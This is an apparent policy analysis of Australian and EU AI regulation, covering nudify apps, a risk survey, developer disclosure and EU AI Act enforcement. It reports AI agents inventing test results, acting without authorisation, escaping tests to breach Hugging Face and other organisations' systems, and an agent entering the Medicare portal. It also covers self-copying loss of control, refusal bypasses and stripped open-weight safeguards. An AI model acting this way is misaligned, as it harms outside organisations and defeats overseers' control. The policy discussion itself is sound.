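The starting dates make Australia look slow. Few Australians had used a nudify app in 2019, and counting from eSafety's 2024 warning would cut the delay for the last of the nudify measures from seven and a half years to about two. Some law also applied during the delays, since eSafety could order the removal of fake intimate images throughout the later years.

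Parliament passed the 2024 offence in about three months, but more than six years had gone by before the government introduced the bill. The nudify power took longer to pass, even though it fills less than two pages of the draft, partly because the government attached it to a much larger reform. According to commentary from UTS (2026), that reform dates back to November 2024, and the government did not respond in full to the review behind it until April 2026. A separate bill on nudify apps could probably have passed sooner.

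### Would a general act have done better?

Suppose a general AI act based on the ten guardrails had been in force in Australia by the start of 2024. That date is generous to the act, because the EU approved its own act only in May 2024 and allowed two years before many of its provisions applied.

The act would have done nothing about Rotondo, who posted images on a website built for that purpose. It would have placed duties such as risk assessment on developers and deployers, and someone who sets out to abuse women would ignore them. Australia would still have needed removal orders to help victims and a criminal offence for police to enforce.

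For nudify services, the act could have helped a little. From late 2024 or earlier, a regulator could have required tests and safeguards covering images of adults as well as children. But it would still have had to find the companies and threaten them with penalties, as eSafety did under the standard. The underlying models would also have been hard to control, because developers had published capable image models by 2022 and an Australian act could not have recalled the copies.

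The act would most likely have made a difference in the case of Grok. xAI was a large, identifiable company, and the misuse was easy to foresee after years of nudify apps. A tester could have found the problem in minutes by uploading a photo and asking the chatbot to undress the person in it. The guardrails would have required xAI to look for such risks and reduce them before release. Whether xAI would have complied depends on who checked its work, which the government never settled.

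A narrower change could have achieved much the same thing. eSafety's standard already required some AI services to test for child sexual abuse material. An equivalent duty covering sexual images of adults who hadn't consented, applied to platforms such as X, would have dealt with Grok's behaviour directly. eSafety had warned the government of the danger in 2024. Supporters of a general act can answer that nobody wrote that duty in time. An act with a broad duty to reduce foreseeable harm can cover a kind of misuse before officials notice it, but only works if someone enforces it, as the unenforceable expectations of 2024 showed.

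eSafety itself had doubts about a single AI act. Its submission warned that a new AI regulator might duplicate existing duties and confuse companies, and that a law written for one technology could fall behind the next. It still supported mandatory guardrails, and preferred a framework act that would give existing regulators shared definitions. That makes eSafety an awkward witness for either side. It had shown that sector rules could impose duties in advance, yet it didn't think they were enough on their own.

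Narrow laws are usually clearer. A person can understand a ban on sharing a fake nude without consent, and an app store that receives an order knows which app to remove. DIGI, an industry group for internet companies, complained that the broader digital duty of care was "too vague" for businesses to know how to comply, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). DIGI has an interest in saying this because its members would have to pay for compliance, but some vagueness is unavoidable in a duty broad enough to cover unlisted kinds of misuse.

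The EU added a narrow rule even after passing a general act. It amended the act to ban nudification apps, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, within days of Australia's new power.

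## The case for a general AI act

Most people who want a general AI act would also keep narrow laws such as the ban on nudify apps. They want an act as well because narrow laws mostly control what people do with AI, while some dangers come from how companies build it. They argue that developers make the decisions that matter most for safety, that no sector regulator oversees them, and that they find out about dangers before anyone else and may not disclose them. They also argue that some possible harms are too large or permanent to wait for, and that Parliament acts too rarely to keep up by amending one law at a time.

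### Who controls the model

Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, a charity that makes policy proposals about humanity's long-term future, accepts that the Therapeutic Goods Administration should deal with AI in medical devices and the Civil Aviation Safety Authority with AI in aviation. But in Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), he is concerned that nobody is in charge of the risks that a general-purpose model carries into every sector. He compares making Australian businesses responsible for those risks to making people install their own airbags.

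Most businesses, such as a small accounting firm that subscribes to a chatbot, can't change the model and have to accept the developer's terms. The charity Good Ancestors argued in *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on cybersecurity, that developers shouldn't use those terms to pass on risks that customers can't manage. A large bank has more power, because it can demand test results and threaten to buy from a competitor. But the bank mostly wants to know whether the model will make mistakes with its customers' money, so it has little reason to pay to test whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon.

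The claim about regulators is also close to correct, since none of them can require a developer to test a general-purpose model before supplying it to other companies. But a statute that covered only those developers would fill that gap without putting duties on a retailer that buys a hiring tool, so this part of the argument supports a narrower law than the 2024 guardrails.

The Gradient Institute, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, thinks a missing regulator is only part of the problem. Its *Response to the Productivity Commission interim report* (2025) calls the commission's recommendations on AI "fundamentally flawed". The institute says the commission's approach can work for some forms of AI, but advanced models are different because nobody can predict what they will become able to do, they have many uses, and scientists don't understand them well. This is a good reason to doubt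 that each regulator can cope alone. It is also a reason to expect mistakes in an AI act, since officials who don't understand how a model works will struggle to decide which tests it should pass.

### Harms that nobody can reverse

Models with published weights are the clearest example of a danger that a country can't deal with afterwards. Good Ancestors cites research in which such models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests in their original form, and about 95% after someone removed their safeguards. Because the developer can't recall the copies, any precaution has to come before release.

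Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, made a similar argument in July 2026. AAP's *Cheating, deceiving* reports that he said AI systems were already deceiving people and doing things their creators never intended, and that the time to get ahead of this was "while it's still confined to the testing lab".

It is much harder to say how likely a disaster is. Michael Noetel, a researcher at the University of Queensland, writes in the university's *Australia's AI safety gap* (2026) that experts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from flying. The flying figure comes from counting deaths over a huge number of flights, whereas the AI figure comes from asking people about something that hasn't happened.

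Even a very serious danger justifies a law only if the law would reduce it. Australia can't stop an American or Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, and Australians could download them whatever an Australian act required. An act would have more effect on models that companies run on their own computers and sell access to in Australia. It might also add to pressure on developers from other countries, though nobody knows by how much.

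### The AI Legislation Stress Test

The main Australian evidence that existing measures are too weak for these dangers is a survey, the AI Legislation Stress Test. Good Ancestors published it on 19 August 2025, two weeks after the Productivity Commission called for a gap analysis and a pause on the guardrails. Sadler was the lead author and Luke Freeman the co-author.

Good Ancestors was an advocate in this debate. It helps organise Australians for AI Safety, the campaign whose logo appears on the press release. Ten days after publishing the survey, it used the results to support a recommendation for an AI act.

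The 64 respondents had expertise in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security or law. According to the press release, they came from top universities, law firms and AI labs. Neither the release nor *Horizon 2* explains how Good Ancestors chose them or how many people declined to take part. This matters because people who already worry about AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about its dangers. Australians for AI Safety quotes contributors including the head of AI safety at one organisation and an AI governance researcher at another.

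The survey described in The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) used the method of the UK's National Risk Assessment. For each of five threats, respondents judged whether the Australian government's current measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe that harm would be.

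The severity scale had five levels, which respondents could reach through either deaths or economic cost:

| Level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1–8 | Under A$20 million |
| Moderate | 9–40 | A$20 million–A$200 million |
| Significant | 41–200 | A$200 million–A$2 billion |
| Severe | 201–1,000 | A$2 billion–A$20 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than A$20 billion |

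In the results below, "likely" means a chance of at least 55%:

| Threat | What it means | Current measures inadequate | Moderate or greater harm likely | Harm would be significant or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | An agent pursues the user's goal incompetently, for example by inventing test results | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | An agent competently does something the user didn't intend or allow | 80% | 47% | 43% |
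| Misuse of open-weight models | Someone removes the safeguards from a model with published weights | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | A model helps people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | A model escapes human control, for example by copying or improving itself | 93% | 18% | 74% |

Respondents thought the most likely threats would usually do less damage. Only 18% expected loss of control to cause moderate harm within five years, but 54% thought it would be catastrophic if it happened. Respondents ranked access to dangerous capabilities as the top priority for policy. The Strategist article puts the likelihood of that threat at 40–50%, compared with 10–20% for loss of control.

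The survey is a useful record of what 64 informed people believed in August 2025, and their agreement that current measures were inadequate is hard to ignore. The differences between threats are less informative. Even if the 64 had been a random sample of experts, the 86% for open-weight misuse would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the gap between it and the 78% for unreliable agents may be due to chance.

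The survey also can't show that Australia needs a general act. Someone who rates current measures as inadequate might equally want an amendment to the criminal code or more money for regulators. Good Ancestors recognised some of this, conceding in the Strategist article that existing regulators have most AI risks under control and concluding in the press release that supporters and opponents of an act within the Labor Party are both partly right.

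The probabilities are also easy to misread. Respondents estimated the chance of at least moderate harm, which could mean nine deaths, but many of their severity ratings were far higher. Reading the two answers together can make a catastrophe look more likely than any respondent said it was. The Strategist article risks this when it compares loss of control with pandemics in both likelihood and consequence. The press release also omits the "if" in the question when it reports that 42% of experts estimated that, without effective regulation, access to dangerous capabilities would kill more than 1,000 Australians a year, or cost over A$20 billion.

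An analysis of a particular law is more convincing evidence of a legal gap than a percentage. The charity Good Ancestors analysed how criminal law applies to AI agents that act without authorisation. Serious crimes generally require both a guilty act and a guilty mind. If a user gives an agent a lawful task and it breaks into a database to finish the job, the user didn't intend the break-in, and a court can't convict the agent because it isn't a person. Ten months after this analysis, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal, and it was unclear whether anyone had broken Australian law (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*). The gap Good Ancestors described was real, but Parliament could close it by amending the criminal law.

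Other surveys give different impressions depending on how researchers ask the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at the University of Queensland and the research group MIT FutureTech, reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views between them. The 272 participants assessed 24 risks and judged 18 more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. This broadly supports the Stress Test, although the two surveys aren't entirely separate, since one Stress Test contributor worked at MIT FutureTech.

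Researchers at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they report "a very different story" from the headlines about existential threats. The results don't necessarily conflict, because someone can think a catastrophe is 10% likely and still worry more about something else. But Good Ancestors asked its respondents to rate five large threats, so its survey couldn't measure how much they worried about those threats compared with, say, discrimination.

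### What developers know and what they disclose

Developers usually learn of problems first because they test the models and can see how people use them. For example, only OpenAI could have counted the people who sent ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and it published data showing that there were 1.2 million of them a week.

That example also shows that developers sometimes disclose risks. In 2025 OpenAI and Google warned that new models might help people with little expertise make biological or chemical weapons. But companies choose what to publish and when. OpenAI took about three months to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and later admitted that it should have done so sooner.

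OpenAI handled another incident differently. In July 2026 its models escaped from a test and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The EU had an AI act at the time and Australia did not, which suggests that legal duties may encourage disclosure. Two incidents can't prove this, however, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to be open, since it also told the public.

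Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose what they knew. The parents of Adam Raine, an American teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had released a version of ChatGPT without adequate testing. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who sat on the government's temporary expert group, says that documents from the case show OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards. If so, the lawsuit revealed information that no regulator had obtained, but only because a family went to court after their son's death.

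A duty to report isn't enough if nobody can check the reports. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security experts and concluded that the US government can't verify what frontier labs say about their models, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) bases its advice on the principle of "trust but verify". When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5, it found several ways around the model's refusals, despite OpenAI's safeguards.

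Checking of that kind is expensive. ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, estimates that the UK set aside around A$460 million for its institute in its 2025 spending review. That is about 15 times what Australia gave its own institute for four years. If an Australian act imposed strong reporting duties without more funding, officials would be reading documents they couldn't test. A short statute on incident reporting could also require disclosure without regulating AI across the whole economy.

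### How often Parliament acts

Ed Husic used the whack-a-mole comparison to argue for an act several months before The Conversation did. In August 2025, as a backbencher, he told Sakkal (*Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation*, 2025) that dealing with AI problems one by one would only lead to corrections later. After nearly two years of consultation, he had decided it was better to "get a solid framework up front".

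There is good evidence that Australian governments can be slow. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, told ABC News (2026) that most of Australia's privacy law dates from before the internet and called it "dangerously out of date". The Australian Government took about 16 months to answer a Senate committee's final report on AI. Kate Chaney, the independent MP who proposed the ban on deepfake tools, argues in her *AI Policy Whitepaper* that the government has too little AI expertise to respond quickly.

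However, Parliament dealt with the deepfake offence quickly once the government introduced a bill. Ministers can neglect a general act too. Husic's guardrails never became a bill, and InnovationAus' *Treasury 'hard heads' holding back tech sector* reports that in June 2025 he doubted there would be an act before the next election.

An AI act would also need amending. If Parliament can't keep consumer and privacy law up to date, it will probably struggle to do the same for a law about a faster-moving technology. Parliament's slowness is therefore a good reason to let someone else update the rules, but not to put detailed rules into one act.

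### Different acts under the same name

Supporters of an AI act have different laws in mind. Husic wanted mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI to protect children, health, civil liberties and legal rights. He argued that a technology likely to affect "every corner of the economy" needs an economy-wide approach, and that an act would give the public confidence. But electricity also affects every corner of the economy, and Australia regulates it through many laws.

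Walsh told the National Press Club in 2026 that new harms from AI would need "fresh laws", as Information Age reported. His example, making it an offence to share deepfake nudes, is a narrow amendment and doesn't show why Australia needs a general act. He was more persuasive when he asked what made Australia so special that it could get the benefits of AI without the kinds of law that other countries were introducing. He also compared AI with social media, which governments began to regulate seriously only after a generation of children had grown up with it.

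Digital rights groups care more about how governments and companies treat people. Electronic Frontiers Australia wants an act modelled on the EU's, with compulsory risk assessments in fields such as health care, policing and finance. It wants Parliament to define high-risk and prohibited uses, including some that infer emotions or manipulate people subliminally. It argues that significant harms can go undetected and spread instantly, and that after-the-fact enforcement would further burden already stretched regulators. In a submission, Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026) also asked for an independent AI regulator, a human rights act and published contracts between governments and AI companies. Digital Rights Watch also wants separate AI legislation, and points to harms that have already happened, such as biased health care software and chatbots that encourage delusions.

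Good Ancestors focuses on the companies that build the most capable models. It supported the 2024 guardrails in general, but its *Mandatory Guardrails* warned that imposing the same duties on every developer and deployer would probably overregulate some, underregulate others, or both. The act Good Ancestors proposes would make leading labs publish their safety policies and a "scorecard" for each new model. A regulator or minister could require companies to follow recognised safety standards, and models with published weights would need safeguards that are especially hard to remove.

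These proposals could treat the same product differently. Suppose an employer buys software marketed as able to read job applicants' emotions from video interviews. Electronic Frontiers Australia's act might ban it. Husic's guardrails would probably have allowed it after testing, as long as the employer told applicants about it. Good Ancestors' act might not affect it unless the regulator adopted a standard for that kind of product. A minister who promised "an AI act" could satisfy one of these groups and disappoint the others.

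The Australian Council of Trade Unions asked for a law to bar AI from businesses that can't reach agreement with their workers. The Law Council of Australia, in its response to the Productivity Commission, opposed a comprehensive AI act but also opposed pausing the guardrails. It wanted duties that apply before harm occurs.

### Keeping an act up to date

Definitions in an AI act can date quickly. Tim Ayres raised this objection in June 2026, a month before the government announced mandatory standards, telling ABC News he was "yet to be persuaded" that an act developed in 2026 would be adequate for 2027, "let alone 2030". An act written in 2021, before chatbots became popular, might well have left out general-purpose models, as the EU's first draft did.

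One remedy is a framework law, which sets general duties and leaves the details to others. Parliament might require developers to take reasonable steps to find and reduce serious risks, and a regulator would decide which tests count as reasonable. Unlike the framework act proposed in 2024, this law would bind companies directly. The Australian Academy of Science's *Is the Australian science system prepared for AI?* favours adaptable frameworks because they help governments respond to uncertainty.

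The regulator would set the detailed rules in delegated standards, like eSafety's binding standard for high-risk AI services. Good Ancestors proposes letting the regulator adopt international standards instead of writing its own, and notes that Australia already does this in telecommunications and aviation. If experts found a better way to test AI models for hacking ability, the regulator could require it within months, without a new bill.

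Many proposals use a compute threshold to decide which models the rules cover. Compute means the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it like this:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 4.5 × 10^25 calculations. Australia's industry department suggested two thresholds in 2024, 10^25 and 10^26, and this model would exceed only the first.

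A compute threshold has the advantage that a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, but compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If better methods produced an equally capable model with a tenth of the calculations, it would fall below both thresholds. Cheaper computing could also bring many ordinary models above them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which put 98 statements to 166 experts, noted that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. Parliament would do better to let the regulator change the number than to fix it in the act.

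Statutory review, which Breyer preferred to sunset clauses, deals with faults that a regulator can't correct. The act would require an independent review after perhaps three years and a government response by a deadline. However, ministers could receive a good review and still change nothing.

All of these remedies take decisions away from Parliament. Members can change a bill line by line, but they can't rewrite a delegated rule made by a regulator. They normally have 15 sitting days after the rule reaches Parliament to start an attempt to disallow it. Few members will have time to study a technical standard on testing AI models, so most of these rules would stand by default.

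International standards create a further problem because AI companies' staff help write them. Australian delegated rules normally adopt an outside standard as it exists on a particular day. If Parliament let later versions apply automatically, an overseas committee could change Australian companies' duties without a decision by any Australian official. The regulator should at least have to approve each new version and publish its reasons.

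Parliament can also keep the political decisions for itself. A regulator can answer technical questions, such as how to test a model for hacking ability. Elected politicians should decide which kinds of company the law covers, how large the fines are and whether the government can block a model's release, even if that makes those parts of the act slower to change.

### Selling to a small market

Opponents of an act told Sakkal that Australian law would do little to prevent harm because no major AI company is based in Australia. Bello y Villarino and Fraser agree that the country has limited influence over AI, unlike in mining, where it is a leading producer.

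A country can still set conditions for companies that sell in its market. Foreign carmakers have to meet Australian design rules, and the government's planned AI standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. This gives a regulator some power over companies with Australian customers, offices or data centres.

Enforcement is harder against a company with no presence in the country. Courts generally won't collect another country's fines, so the regulator would have to rely on blocking the service or warning its customers. eSafety has made several foreign nudify services withdraw, so such pressure can work. Withdrawal was a good result in those cases, but if a developer withdrew the best model for finding software flaws from Australia, Australian companies would find it harder to defend their systems.

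The law firm King & Wood Mallesons raised this concern in *KWM submission discussion paper on safe and responsible AI in Australia*, which asked the government to minimise burdens unique to Australia so that the country would keep its access to overseas AI. Google made a similar threat in November 2026, when it said that an Australian internet safety bill could cut under-18s off from Gmail, iTnews reported.

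Whether a company would leave depends on what the law requires. A lab that made A$300 million a year in Australia, for example, would be unlikely to give that up over a test that costs A$5 million. If it already ran the same test for European regulators, complying in Australia would cost it almost nothing more. But if Australia alone required changes to the model, the lab might delay its Australian release or offer an older version. Some customers might then switch to models with published weights and weaker safeguards, which would make Australia less safe.

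Australia can also lose access to AI models for reasons unrelated to its own laws. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order came two days after one of the models was released publicly.

American pressure may matter more than market size. Husic told ABC News that his own government "blinked" on AI regulation because it feared a fight with President Trump, who was already unhappy about Australia's social media laws. Ayres denied that the Trump administration was a factor, and pointed out that Australia had gone ahead with its ban on social media for under-16s.

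Australia has some bargaining power because AI companies want its land and energy for data centres. Microsoft announced a A$25 billion investment in April 2026. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, argued in SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026) that clear rules and a simple way to verify compliance would attract investors. He may be right about clear rules, but companies also make demands. The host of an interview with Ayres said that Anthropic's Jeff Bleich had expressed respect for Australia's right to make its own rules. The host added that the company had been "very clear" about needing a copyright deal before it made Australia its second home.

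Good Ancestors draws the opposite conclusion from the size of Australia's market. It wants Australia to be "courageous" and use its domestic rules to shape behaviour overseas. Australia's social media ban for under-16s gives this idea some support, because other governments followed it. A small country probably has more influence when it tries a rule early that others can copy than when it demands a change that only it wants.

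### The cost to smaller companies

Compliance costs can also favour the largest developers. Suppose testing and reporting cost every developer A$2 million a year. That would be 20% of a start-up's revenue of A$10 million, but only 0.01% of a large company's revenue of A$20 billion. Michelle Ananda-Rajah, a Labor senator who used to research AI for diagnosing disease, told Sakkal that she was "trenchantly opposed" to Husic's act because it would hold back a local AI industry. Australian companies such as Maincode, which is developing a local alternative to ChatGPT, would have to compete with labs that already employ large safety teams.

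Lawmakers can reduce the problem by giving smaller companies fewer duties. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require the biggest AI companies to hire an independent body to assess them continuously. This would apply to only about five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An earlier American draft based its thresholds on revenue alone, so a well-funded lab with no revenue could have trained a frontier model without any duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, basic reporting duties would begin when a developer passes a compute threshold, regardless of its revenue.

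A company's size is still an imperfect guide to the danger it poses. A five-person company that strips the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model might fall below every threshold. Good Ancestors proposes requiring the original developer to build stronger safeguards. This would spare the small company the expense but could discourage developers from publishing weights. Many small companies depend on open-weight models because they are cheap to adapt.

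Duties on developers could save other businesses money. Most small businesses use AI models rather than build them. If a lab had to publish reliable test results, thousands of Australian companies that use its model wouldn't each have to investigate the same risks. The lab might pass on some of the cost in its prices, but it would spread that cost over customers around the world.

Supporters add that an act would help businesses by making customers trust AI more. Terry Flew, a University of Sydney professor who signed a 2025 letter to the new industry ministers, said that people who don't trust AI "will be reluctant to use it", according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*. The evidence for this is mixed. In University of Melbourne research that Good Ancestors cites, half of Australians used AI regularly, though only 36% were willing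 to trust it.

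## General AI acts elsewhere: the EU, South Korea and Japan

People on both sides of Australia's debate cite the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021. The act has been taking effect in stages since February 2025. It is the best available test of a law made in advance, but an incomplete one, because its rules on high-risk uses don't apply yet. South Korea and Japan have since passed their own general acts, with much weaker sanctions.

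### Four levels of risk

The EU sorts AI systems into risk levels, mainly by what people use them for. The law firm Cooley (2025) lists the levels as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The EU bans unacceptable uses, such as scoring people unfairly in ways that threaten their rights. High-risk uses include screening job applicants. Companies that sell or use high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight, much as they would have under Australia's abandoned guardrails.

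Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency rules. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Spam filters pose minimal risk and face no special rules.

### Duties on general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so the act regulates it separately. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, every company that supplies one in the EU must:

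- document how it trained and tested the model
- explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by then. A company that publishes its model's weights under a free licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". This roughly means that the model's most advanced abilities could do harm on a scale that affects the whole EU market or society.

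The act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of a model above that line must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk, so a developer wouldn't necessarily avoid the designation by training more efficiently.

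*Article 51* also requires the European Commission to update the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, which it can do without a new statute. This addresses much of the worry that compute thresholds go out of date, provided the Commission acts. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026.

Developers of models with systemic risk have four further duties. *Article 55* requires them to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists adequate cybersecurity as the fourth duty. Someone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards.

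### The code of practice

Phrases such as "without undue delay" are vague, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk.

A developer that signs this chapter writes a framework setting out which risks it will accept and how it will measure them. It tests each new model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It normally also brings in independent evaluators, and it gives the AI Office a report on the results by the time it releases the model.

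The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A developer has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. OpenAI, which took three months to report its agent's breach of the Medicare portal in Australia, signed the code. It would probably have had five days to report the same kind of breach at a European health portal.

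Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet its duties under the act and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* sets out this requirement from the text of the act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

This arrangement is practical because officials know less than developers about how to test a model. But developers largely choose their own limits for acceptable risk. A company that set them too high could follow its framework faithfully and still release a dangerous model, unless the AI Office challenged those limits.

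### What the first draft left out

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI systems by their intended purpose, such as hiring or policing, so a model that could help with either didn't fit this approach.

In December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT came out, EU member states adopted a negotiating position with a section on general-purpose AI. They must have drafted most of it before the release, but they left the detailed requirements for later. The European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed relying on codes of conduct instead, and negotiators did not agree on the present rules until December 2023.

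The EU's original plan therefore lacked the part of the act that matters most for frontier AI. Lawmakers could add it because the bill was still being negotiated when the technology changed. If the EU had passed the 2021 draft within a year, its general AI act would have had no specific duties for companies like OpenAI.

That is poor evidence of foresight, but it isn't a reason to do nothing. Because a bill already existed, lawmakers could add the new duties to it, and they agreed on them about a year after ChatGPT's release. Starting a new law would probably have taken longer. The episode mostly supports acts that regulators can update. The Commission can now change the compute threshold by itself, but it would still need a new law to impose a kind of duty that nobody thought of in 2023.

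### The Digital Omnibus

The EU began amending its AI Act before all of it had taken effect. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to several digital laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated the AI changes from the rest and passed them quickly because the duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date.

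Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the dates changed because the technical standards companies needed were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. The compliance burden was also "heavier than expected".

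The delay matters to job applicants because the rules on hiring software will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Even then, most of the rules will not apply to a tool already on the market unless its maker changes the design significantly. A software firm therefore has some reason to release its product in November 2027, before the rules begin, and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

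The omnibus also moved partly towards sector law. Machinery containing AI will mostly come under the EU's machinery rules, and the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to those rules. Employers must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

*EU reaches tentative deal on simpler AI rules* (Vaid, 2026) called the provisional deal in May "watered-down". The European Union maintained that it wasn't reducing protection. Some of these changes fit Coffee's theory that business weakens a law once public attention fades. They also fit Romano's view that lawmakers need to repair their mistakes, since companies can't easily follow standards that don't exist. Because of the delay, nobody has learned whether the high-risk duties work.

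### A general act amended after a scandal

One part of the omnibus made the act stricter by banning nudify apps. Lawmakers added the ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal, after the Grok scandal at the start of 2026. It began to apply that December.

The original act had required labels on deepfakes, but a label does little to reduce the harm a fake nude does to the woman in it. In January 2026 the Commission used another EU law, the Digital Services Act, to open a formal investigation into X's use of Grok. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) treats such cases as a sign that the Commission was already using its other digital laws against the risks of generative AI.

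National governments disagreed about adding the ban. In comments to the Council of the EU, where they negotiate, Ireland supported a ban, while Finland objected that new prohibitions would make the law less predictable and might delay the whole bill. Finland's objection was reasonable, because if the bill had missed the August deadline, the high-risk duties would have started before the supporting standards were ready.

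The European Union's ban on AI systems that make fake nudes is broader than Australia's power over apps "mainly" for making them. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose. It also covers any system that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without major technical changes, if its developer hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this. It can therefore cover general-purpose chatbots that lack effective safeguards. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

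The ban took effect about 11 months after the scandal, and Australia's power over nudify apps took roughly as long. But Europe was lucky that an amending bill with an urgent deadline was already going through the legislature. If the scandal had happened in 2025, the ban might have had to wait for such a bill.

The EU had a general act but still had to legislate after an incident. That case isn't a fair test of the act's duties on general-purpose models, though, because the Commission had no power to enforce them when the scandal over the incident broke.

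### Enforcement since August 2026

That power began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

The AI Office is fairly small for this job. Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, who may alert it to systemic risks.

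Officials used the new powers quickly. By early September the Commission had asked some unnamed leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations.

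Both incidents began in tests. OpenAI's was the Hugging Face breach, and in Anthropic's a model got into the systems of three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Having an act is an advantage here, because a government without one could have asked the same questions but might have had to accept the documents the companies volunteered.

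Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### Does the act cover testing?

The Commission may have trouble winning these cases. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. Lawyers have argued that this exemption covers both incidents. The privacy professionals' association IAPP's guide *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before they go on the market.

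There are also some good arguments that Article 55 covers the incidents. It requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If a model was already on sale when it was tested, it would also be hard to say that the test took place before release.

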